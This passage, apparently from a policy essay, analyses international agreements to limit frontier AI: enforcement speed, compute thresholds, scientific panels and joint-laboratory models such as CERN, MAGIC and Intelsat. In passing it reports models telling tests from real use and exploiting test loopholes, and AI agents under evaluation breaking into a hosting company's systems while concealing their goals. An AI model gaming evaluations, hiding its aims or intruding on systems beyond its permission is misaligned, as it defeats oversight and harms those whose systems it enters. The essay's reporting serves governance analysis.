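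Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing it 0, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. A disaster caused by the race would cost each side 200. A shared limit would remove that risk and leave the leader with 60 and the follower with 40. If the probability of disaster is *r*, racing is worth this much to the leader:

80(1 − r) − 200r = 80 − 280r

The leader prefers the limit only if *r* is above 1/14, or about 7%. Racing is worth at most 20 to the follower, so the follower prefers the limit however small the risk. If the limit instead gave the leader 75 and the follower 25, the follower would still accept, and the leader would prefer the limit if *r* were above about 2%. The Washington Naval Treaty was a bargain of this kind, since it allowed Japan a smaller fleet. An unequal limit may therefore be easier to agree on, but it is open to the fairness objection.

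In this example the follower asks for cooperation and the leader refuses, which is roughly how Xi and Trump sounded in Shenzhen. Xi's call for cooperation is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a real limit, because he risks little by making it while the other side is refusing.

A second objection is that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. China could answer that the United States withdrew from the Iran deal while Iran was complying with it, and has left the Paris Agreement twice. An agreement would need to protect each side against the other's bad faith, through inspections and terms that neither could easily abandon after taking the benefits.

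Some doubt that inspection could do this. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" because of military secrecy, the number of users and the variety of systems AI can be built into. These are good reasons not to attempt a comprehensive ban, but they count for less against a limit on a few enormous training runs, which need a great many chips in a small number of places.

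A more awkward problem, Leicht argues, is that oversight in China would have to cover smuggled chips. If China declared these chips honestly, it would confirm that buyers had evaded American export controls, and might identify the smugglers. China would have little reason to do this unless the United States promised not to use the declaration for prosecutions or new sanctions. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips already smuggled, which American politicians could attack as a reward for smuggling.

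Leicht's main argument is that an institution designed around governments' current interests will not fit their later ones, because governments disagree about how important AI is and their views will keep changing during years of negotiation. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed once governments began to see AI as a matter of economic strategy and security. Leicht expects useful agreements to be narrow and to come after a shock, and would rather have short proposals ready for that moment.

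The Chernobyl disaster supports this view. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September states had adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. But they negotiated it at the IAEA, which had already existed for 29 years. Leicht's own favourite example, the 2015 Iran deal, also relied on IAEA inspectors. Weak institutions built early can become useful when a crisis brings governments' interests together. So a new AI body would not have failed merely because the leading powers gave it little to do at first, though it would need some technical work to keep its staff competent in the meantime.

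### What would happen to a violator?

Wasil and colleagues describe one suspected or proven violation of each of five security arrangements. Few of the responses were quick.

| Arrangement | Violation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Iran hid enrichment sites until 2002 | Referral to the Security Council and first UN sanctions in 2006; a deal in 2015 |
| New START | Russia refused inspections from August 2022 | A formal American accusation in January 2023; Russia suspended its participation a month later |
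| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria used sarin in April 2017 | American missile strikes three days later; loss of voting rights in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme | Little until defectors exposed it; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Other members accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists | Some members coordinated new controls outside the arrangement |

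These cases show how long a response takes once a government has decided to risk being caught. Deterrence had already failed in them, so they can't show how many other governments obeyed because they feared detection.

Suppose inspectors read chip logs every 30 days and take two weeks to re-run suspicious work, and governments then need two more weeks to agree on a response. In the worst case, they agree after 58 days, which leaves 32 days to stop a 90-day training run. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute ninefold, the same chips could finish in ten days, before inspectors read the next log. A finished model is also ready to use, without the delay between obtaining nuclear material and building a weapon, and its owner can copy it.

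Referral to the Security Council would be far too slow. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's nuclear sites and the first UN sanctions. Referral would also be useless against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both can veto any resolution.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a party reported a serious violation, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Thirty days is quick enough to matter during a long AI training run. The permanent members accepted this procedure for Iran, but there is no sign that they would accept it for themselves.

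Suppliers could stop selling chips to a violator within days. Belfield expects such an embargo to hurt because chips go out of date quickly. If world computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, a state that could buy no more chips would lose most of its share within a year, but only about a quarter of it in the first 90 days. The state would also keep the chips it had, and better algorithms could let them do more each year. An embargo would therefore make a violator fall behind its rivals, but would not stop it from finishing a dangerous model.

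A remote switch would act faster. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop working without it. If the certificates lasted a week, withholding them would end an illegal run within a week. No other response on this scale could reliably work in time without violence. But China would be reluctant to run its economy on chips that Washington could turn off, and a hacker who broke into the system could turn them off too. The switch also wouldn't work on Chinese-made chips or on chips already sold without it. Requiring both powers to approve each certificate could be fairer, but then either could stop the other's lawful work.

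Force can also work quickly, as it did in Syria, although the Syrian government used chemical weapons again a year later. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They think this threat already discourages such attempts. The threat depends on rivals knowing what is happening inside the data centres, and sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Missile strikes on American or Chinese soil could start a nuclear war, so a threat to launch them over a breach of a compute limit would be hard to believe.

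A penalty that comes too late to stop a violation can still deter one if the violator expects to suffer from it. It would not deter a state that expects its new model to give it a lasting advantage over whoever would impose the penalty. In that case, an agreement between rivals would depend on preventing forbidden training runs from starting, or on setting limits low enough that a single violation would not give the violator such an advantage.

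### What the current initiatives require

In late 2026, governments were making proposals well short of anything that would need such enforcement.

| Initiative | Who is behind it | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | Talks and a way to send alerts, with no published threshold for sending one |
| UN framework convention, September | Suggested by Singapore | Nothing yet |
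| Declaration on frontier AI, September | The EU and more than 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway | Nothing by itself; it calls for binding oversight by governments |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts, as political promises |
| Global framework, 23 November | UN Secretary-General Guterres | Nothing; it is a request to governments |

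Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that a framework convention was one option to explore. A convention like the climate one would leave any limits to later agreements. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also wanted an institution to set technical standards, and gave the IAEA and the UN's telecommunications agency as examples. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also asked for a common legal framework.

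The Paris Call has the advantage of including companies that build frontier models. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it alongside countries including France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the words "where appropriate" let each signatory decide when outside testing applies. The declaration led by Finland and Norway goes further by demanding binding government oversight, but the United States and China have the most frontier AI to oversee.

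Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline is short but not unrealistic for an agreement that imposes few obligations. Negotiators took about 15 months to write the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding emissions limits.

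## How could an agreement keep up with the speed of AI?

Guterres has asked governments for a global AI framework within a year. They could probably sign something by then, but earlier treaties took much longer to become useful. The table shows the number of years since the first alarm in brackets.

| Problem | First alarm | Treaty | Working checks | First major repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945: Hiroshima | 1968 (23) | 1972 (27): model inspection agreement | 1997 (52): Additional Protocol |
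| Nuclear tests | 1954: fallout from an American test in the Pacific | 1996 (42) | 1995 (41): full-scale trial of the sensor network | None; the treaty is not in force |
| Ozone loss | 1974: Molina and Rowland's warning | 1987 (13) | 1989 (15): yearly national reports | 1990 (16): full phase-out of CFCs |
| Climate change | 1979: US National Academy of Sciences report | 1992 (13) | 2003 (24): yearly expert reviews of rich countries' emissions | 1997 (18): Kyoto's binding limits |

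Some of these dates are debatable. The 1963 treaty banned most kinds of nuclear test after only nine years, and the climate treaty took four years instead of 13 if the alarm came in 1988, when governments set up the IPCC. The time from signing a treaty to strengthening it is less debatable. The ozone treaty's members strengthened it after three years because they had planned to revisit it. Governments took 29 years after the NPT to strengthen nuclear inspections with the Additional Protocol, and did so only after the shock of Iraq's secret programme.

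AI can advance a great deal in three years. Epoch AI set the scale of its capabilities index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. At the pace from August 2025 to November 2026, three years would add almost 60 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

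Another measure is the length of the software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months for leading systems. If that continued for three years, a limit of one hour would grow to between 35 and 512 hours, or about one week to three months of full-time work. The trend may not last, but negotiators can't safely assume that it will stop.

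### Changing a limit without a new treaty

A change to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster route for chemicals already on its list. A member circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every member six months after official notification. A state that loses the vote must comply or withdraw, which requires a year's notice. Standing panels of experts on science, environmental effects and technology review the evidence at least every four years, so the parties usually have a recent review to draw on.

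The IAEA can change its methods under the agreements it already has. In the mid-1990s it began taking swipe samples at declared sites without asking states to ratify anything. Wider access required each state to accept the Additional Protocol separately. That protocol lets the IAEA's Board update its lists of reportable equipment on expert advice, and changes take effect after four months. States can still resist, as Iran did in 2007 when it announced that it would go back to an older rule on when to report new facilities. The agency replied that no state could change the arrangement alone, but it could not make Iran comply.

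A change to the technical annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention is approved if the convention's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. It then takes effect 180 days after notification. If any member objects, the full conference decides. The first additions to the list of banned chemicals, which covered the Novichok nerve agents, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury.

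As AI training becomes more efficient, a compute threshold might have to fall to a third of its level each year to keep blocking the same result. In that case, if changing the threshold takes *L* years, the old one will be too high by a factor of 3^*L* by the time the new one replaces it.

| Procedure | Time it takes | Old threshold too high by |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board updates a list | 4 months after the vote | 1.4 times |
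| Chemical weapons annex, with no objection | 9 months | 2.3 times |
| Montreal adjustment | About a year | 3 times |
| Paris pledges | 5 years | 243 times |
| Amendment that needs ratifying (Kigali, until the United States joined) | 6 years | 729 times |

Only the first three could manage a compute threshold. The European Union already has a comparable power, since the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. But the EU can outvote a reluctant member on many subjects, and nobody could outvote the United States or China.

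The Montreal rule on majorities suggests a compromise: lowering the threshold would need the consent of both powers and most other members. Each power would then have a veto, and the one with better algorithms would be tempted to use it. The veto would do less harm if the threshold fell automatically. It could drop by about 30% every four months, from 10²⁷ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ after a year, unless both powers voted to pause the reductions. The Iran deal's snapback used the same kind of default.

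A state that thought the cut was too steep could ask an expert panel to review the evidence, but would have to observe the lower threshold in the meantime. The panel would need its own estimates of efficiency. If efficiency actually grew fivefold a year, a threshold that fell threefold a year would be 2.8 times too high after two years. If progress slowed, the schedule would soon cover ordinary commercial training, and companies would press their governments to leave the agreement. An automatic schedule is still better than one that requires rivals to agree several times a year.

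### What the IPCC gains and loses by consensus

Expert advice is more useful to negotiators if governments accept it, and the IPCC gets that acceptance through a slow procedure. Volunteer scientists assess published research and answer comments from other experts and from governments. They then draft a summary for policymakers, which delegates from up to 195 governments approve line by line. The governments accept the underlying chapters as a whole, and the scientists can reject any wording in the summary that contradicts those chapters.

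For the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 papers and answered about 78,000 comments. The volume came out almost eight years after the previous one on that subject, but the approval session took only two weeks. Most of the time therefore goes into writing and review.

Governments can also cut content during approval. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The full chapter remained, but far fewer officials read it. However, a government that has approved a finding will struggle to dismiss it later. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait contested the wording on human responsibility for warming, but the final summary still included the finding of a "discernible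 human influence" on the climate.

The reports' effect on policy is harder to judge. The first came out in 1990, and governments began negotiating the climate convention soon afterwards. The clearest case is the 2018 report, which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Britain's official climate advisers used it when they recommended a net-zero target, and Parliament adopted one in 2019. But global emissions kept rising, and the reports seem to have done more to help governments choose targets than to make them willing to pay for meeting those targets.

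Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The ozone panels give scientists more of that freedom because governments do not approve their summaries line by line, and the parties still acted on them.

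### Two scientific bodies for AI

Neither of the main international assessments of AI has copied the IPCC's approval procedure.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain | A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Risks, benefits and social effects, excluding military uses |
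| Who decides the text | An independent writing team | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who give feedback | They receive the findings |
| Cycle | Roughly yearly: January 2025 and February 2026 | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that safety testing before release had become less reliable. Models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI, but most such measures remained voluntary. The United States backed the first edition of the report but not the second, which weakens it as a shared basis for talks with China, which nominated an adviser.

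The UN panel has two members each from the United States and China. It published its preliminary report in July 2026, four months after its first meeting, and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company commitments, and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work in practice. The panel and Bengio and colleagues both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may be too late to act on it. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

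The panel's first brief was faster still. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the panel had published an assessment, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. It found that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought basic security practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. To have the brief ready for world leaders' meetings in New York, the panel released it unedited, which the IPCC would never do with a summary.

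Disputes over wording can arise even when governments are left out. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the panel defines AI systems without mentioning the people who design and train them, which could lead policymakers to overlook developers' responsibility. The panel's mandate is a more serious limitation for arms control. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, so it could advise on how fast training is becoming more efficient but not on what a military model can do.

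The panel's influence will depend on what governments do with its findings. The panel must present them at each session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings" among governments before a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session ended with governments still divided over what AI governance should cover and which institutions should carry it out.

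### Testing the checks before there is a treaty

Scientists worked out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests long before governments were ready to sign one. They began with very poor shared data. After the first fully contained underground explosion, in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission said that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away, then changed the figure to 3,700 km when other scientists protested. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recalls that experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. The Soviet side estimated that this network would leave about 20 ambiguous events of at least five kilotons a year, while the American side estimated 100.

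Nobody built that network. After another experts' meeting in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a monitoring system. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, and they did not have to agree on whether to ban nuclear tests.

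The group started with measurements that analysts read off paper charts and sent by telex over the world's weather-reporting network. It ran its first global trial in 1984. A second, in 1991, added full recordings of ground movements, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia. The third trial began full-scale operation in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. Ringdal (1996), the group's former scientific secretary, credited the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty.

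The group took two decades, which was longer than the scientific work required. By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963. The rest of the delay was largely political, as is the treaty's failure to enter into force since 1996. Joint testing can therefore have a system ready for when governments want one, but it cannot create the political will to adopt it.

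Daley thinks an AI version would need short cycles that participants can revise, and could begin with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones. The seismologists practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which revealed no military secrets. AI researchers could practise on small models trained from public data. An American and a Chinese team could each train one, falsify part of the training record and see whether the other team found the false part by re-running samples. They could also measure how much each check revealed, how long it took to raise an alarm and how fast the compute needed for a fixed result was falling. That rate would give negotiators a starting point for an automatic threshold.

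Such trials would be cheap and would not require either government to accept a limit. They would be less realistic than the seismic trials, because a small public model is much easier to inspect than a secret cluster. An earthquake, by contrast, sends out the same kinds of waves as a bomb. The teams would have to repeat the trials on larger systems, with people trying hard to cheat, before either government could rely on the results.

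## Would a joint laboratory modelled on CERN make AI development safer?

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. Others had already used the phrase for different projects, from shared computers for scientists to a secret laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced systems.

| Project | Members | Money | Secrecy | How it might reduce risk |
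|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing for open science | EU countries and their researchers | €107 million for a pilot | Little | Gives public researchers the means to study AI |
| Joint safety institute | Any state willing to pay | No agreed figure | Open research, but companies' models stay protected | Pays for safety work that companies neglect |
| European frontier laboratory | European states and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Stricter as models become more dangerous | Builds more reliable models and sets an example |
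| Sole international developer | Ideally every state, including the United States and China | No agreed figure | Extreme | Ends the race and builds only what it can show to be safe |

Only the sole developer would stop anyone else from building frontier AI.

### What the EU is building

The Commission is carrying out its promise through the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE has no central site. It links existing computers and research centres, and its pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million, as the European Commission announced in *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). Companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have since pledged support, which can include computing time or access to models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools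 for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a network of European AI laboratories, think the EU's plans fall short of a real CERN for AI. They want a research centre founded by treaty and under public control, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*.

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will include a laboratory for work on frontier models. The laboratory will start with over €1 billion of public and private money and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report, adds that the laboratory will be open and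 non-profit, and will have 100 million hours of chip time a year.

If those are H100 hours, they come to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even if EFAI used a whole year's allowance on one model, it would have only a seventh of the compute in the 10²⁷ FLOP training run used as an example earlier. If efficiency triples every year, the same allowance could match that run's result within two years, but the leading companies would have advanced further by then.

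In July 2026 the EU also invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). These plans may help European science and industry, but they put no pressure on American or Chinese developers. Any gain in safety therefore depends on what the researchers discover and whether those developers use it.

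### A laboratory for safety research

A joint institute could leave model-building to companies and study how to make their models safe. Chatham House names the computer scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, among those who see a case for international research of this kind. Companies have little reason to pay for tests and auditing tools that would also help their competitors, so a public institute could develop them instead.

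A joint laboratory's researchers would depend on companies for access to models, training data and design details. Leading developers have promised some outsiders access, but only voluntarily. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that outsiders can do useful work on those terms, although the company can withhold evidence. Testing may also require the laboratory to hold a copy of the model, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. Chatham House notes that if the best safety researchers move to a public institute, fewer of them will be inside the companies to notice danger early.

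A safety institute would still be the easiest kind of joint laboratory to start. It wouldn't need the budget of a lab that builds frontier models, and rivals could share some of its work, such as methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, without sharing their latest models.

### A European competitor

The most detailed plan for a European frontier laboratory is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The laboratory's founding members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their governments would set strategy but stay out of daily decisions.

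Under CFG's proposal, outside groups across Europe would do most of the less sensitive research. Staff at a secure central site would build the large models and handle anything that could help an attacker. At least a quarter of staff spending and computing would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. CFG hopes other developers would copy the laboratory's rules on testing and security.

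CFG estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's income in 2025. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in its 2025 accounts, about 50 times CERN's income and nearly ten times what CFG's laboratory would spend on data centres each year. This comparison exaggerates the gap in AI research, because Alphabet's data centres also serve its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers.

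The laboratory could nevertheless afford a very large training run. CFG estimates that buying and connecting 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about €400 million. At that price, the €25 billion set aside for data centres would buy over 300,000 of them, while the 10²⁷ FLOP run needs about 130,000 newer chips. Paying for the next run would be harder. CFG puts the average life of AI chips at four years, whereas CERN's main collider sits in a tunnel dug in the 1980s.

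Hiring could be even harder. CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that can combine public and private money. EuroHPC, a supercomputing body of this type, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, partly because it struggled to recruit specialists. A frontier laboratory would compete for people whom American companies pay far more than most public bodies can.

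### Which of CERN's advantages would carry over?

European governments have the same reason to share the cost of frontier AI as they had with particle accelerators, but the largest American companies do not, because they already have the computers and expect to profit from them. If costs keep rising, though, even a very large company might want partners. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the computers for a 10²⁹ FLOP training run, which might be possible by 2030, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

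CERN must also publish its results, but a frontier laboratory could not safely publish its weights. CFG proposes that the laboratory publish its early models, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and offer the most dangerous only through its own servers. This seems sensible, but the laboratory would become less like CERN as its models improved. Licensing would also put copies in more places, each of which would need protecting.

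Companies could cooperate with CFG's laboratory without giving up commercial work, since they could license its models and share some patent rights. Belfield proposes a more ambitious partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies, which would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Investors are already willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on frontier AI, and Belfield expects the US government to prefer using that money to spending its own. A company that was falling behind might welcome the offer, but the leading company would probably join only in return for a large payment or under a legal order, because it would be giving up profits it expected to keep.

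The most serious difference between CERN and a joint AI laboratory is AI's military value. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage. European states struggled to share even civilian reactors through Euratom. Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter as a precedent, which the United States and several allies developed with the American company Lockheed Martin. Partners that paid more got more access to the technology and earlier deliveries.

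The F-35 programme is good evidence that allies can share military technology, although it became notorious for delays and rising costs. But it provides little evidence that sharing prevents an arms race, because the partners were building a better weapon than their rivals had.

### One more developer, or fewer?

Compared with private and purely national projects, Belfield ranks an allied project first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. Belfield argues that a project with a clear lead has less reason to rush, and that several governments can restrain one another. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they depend heavily on the project having a clear lead. If China believed that the allies were about to gain a lasting advantage, it would have more reason to race or to sabotage the project.

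A European laboratory that competed with existing AI projects without merging any of them could increase the overall risk. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 19%, and a fifth developer with the same 5% chance raises it to about 23%. To offset this increase, the new laboratory's research would have to reduce every developer's chance, including its own, from 5% to about 4%. That might be possible if it found better safety methods and shared them, but not if it mostly built competing products.

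If all five developers merged into one project with a 5% risk, the total risk would fall to 5%. The real risks are unknown, and developers that use similar methods may make the same mistakes, in which case a merger would help less. A merger would also remove the kind of check that CERN's two main detector teams provide on each other's discoveries. A single AI project could keep separate teams too, but they would share an employer, and whoever controlled that employer would have enormous power.

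### Why a monopoly needs limits on everyone else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international body the sole right to train models above a compute threshold. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. Members would share the scientific results and any economic gains.

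MAGIC would handle information in almost the opposite way to CERN. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Reviewers would vet even safety research before sharing it with member states, because some of it could also advance AI capabilities. For instance, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, easier-to-understand model could make the largest models much more capable.

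Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow.

Such a cautious developer would soon fall behind if others could continue as before. *Taking control* (2023) therefore pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers would not have to race other developers. Members would want that cap verified before they gave up their own frontier projects.

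The computing threshold suggested for MAGIC could be hard to enforce. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for models built outside MAGIC, which about 320 H100s, or 40 servers, could reach in 90 days. They expected cloud companies to enforce the limit, since these already track how much computing their customers use, and they would add export controls and a register of chips. But cloud companies cannot monitor a developer that owns its chips, and no inspectorate could be confident of finding every group of 40 servers. A higher threshold would be easier to police but would let outsiders build more capable models. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would accept a ban.

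Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly might need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that lets many developers train under a limit. Inspectors would make sure that nobody outside the project had enough chips for a large training run, without examining what each run was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal report recommended international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants for similar reasons. If the project also had a large enough lead, outsiders might decide that competing was pointless.

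This works only if outsiders have too few chips to train a forbidden model. Ordinary AI services use the same chips, so the monopoly would have to provide most of those services itself or let others keep large clusters, and inspectors would still have to check how those clusters were used. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that a lead offers no protection if even a modest model can help someone make a biological weapon. Preventing that would require some form of worldwide verification.

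Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that a state or group of states could seize control of the monopoly. One remedy would be to require digital keys from several powers before any large training run could start. Another would be to build the data centres where any major power could destroy them. A missile strike could stop a training run, but it would not destroy weights that someone had already copied. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly would be more feasible than non-proliferation or verified limits.

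### Intelsat, a commercial alternative

CERN gives each member one vote, which the United States would be unlikely to accept in a project built on its own technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead suggests Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent.

The United States could have built the satellite network alone but chose to share it, largely to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and to avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it signed temporary agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested in the network, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to the inventions and technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network.

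Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. If members could not agree within 60 days on matters such as the budget or contracts, that requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so if all three sided with the United States, European members could delay those decisions but not block them.

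Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate the initial agreements in return for early control. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Competition from other satellites and from fibre-optic cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

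Intelsat is better evidence than CERN that states can jointly run something with commercial and strategic value. It is weaker evidence that they would share military technology, because armed forces built separate satellite systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from those military programmes. Forethought accepts that military uses will matter more for AI than they did for Intelsat, and suggests limiting full access to a few close allies.

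The promise to renegotiate may also be worth less for AI. Intelsat's members expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen their position in later talks. If early control of AI led to a lasting advantage, the United States could refuse to give up votes, and its partners could not force it to. Forethought leaves open how anyone could enforce commitments against a member in that position.

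The 2025 analysis does not argue that a joint project is desirable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further, arguing that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly would again require restraining outsiders. Intelsat's founders left out the Soviet Union, whose rival network stayed small and did them little harm. But a monopoly founded by American allies would fail if China kept training frontier models, and China would have little reason to stop for a project where it had no vote.
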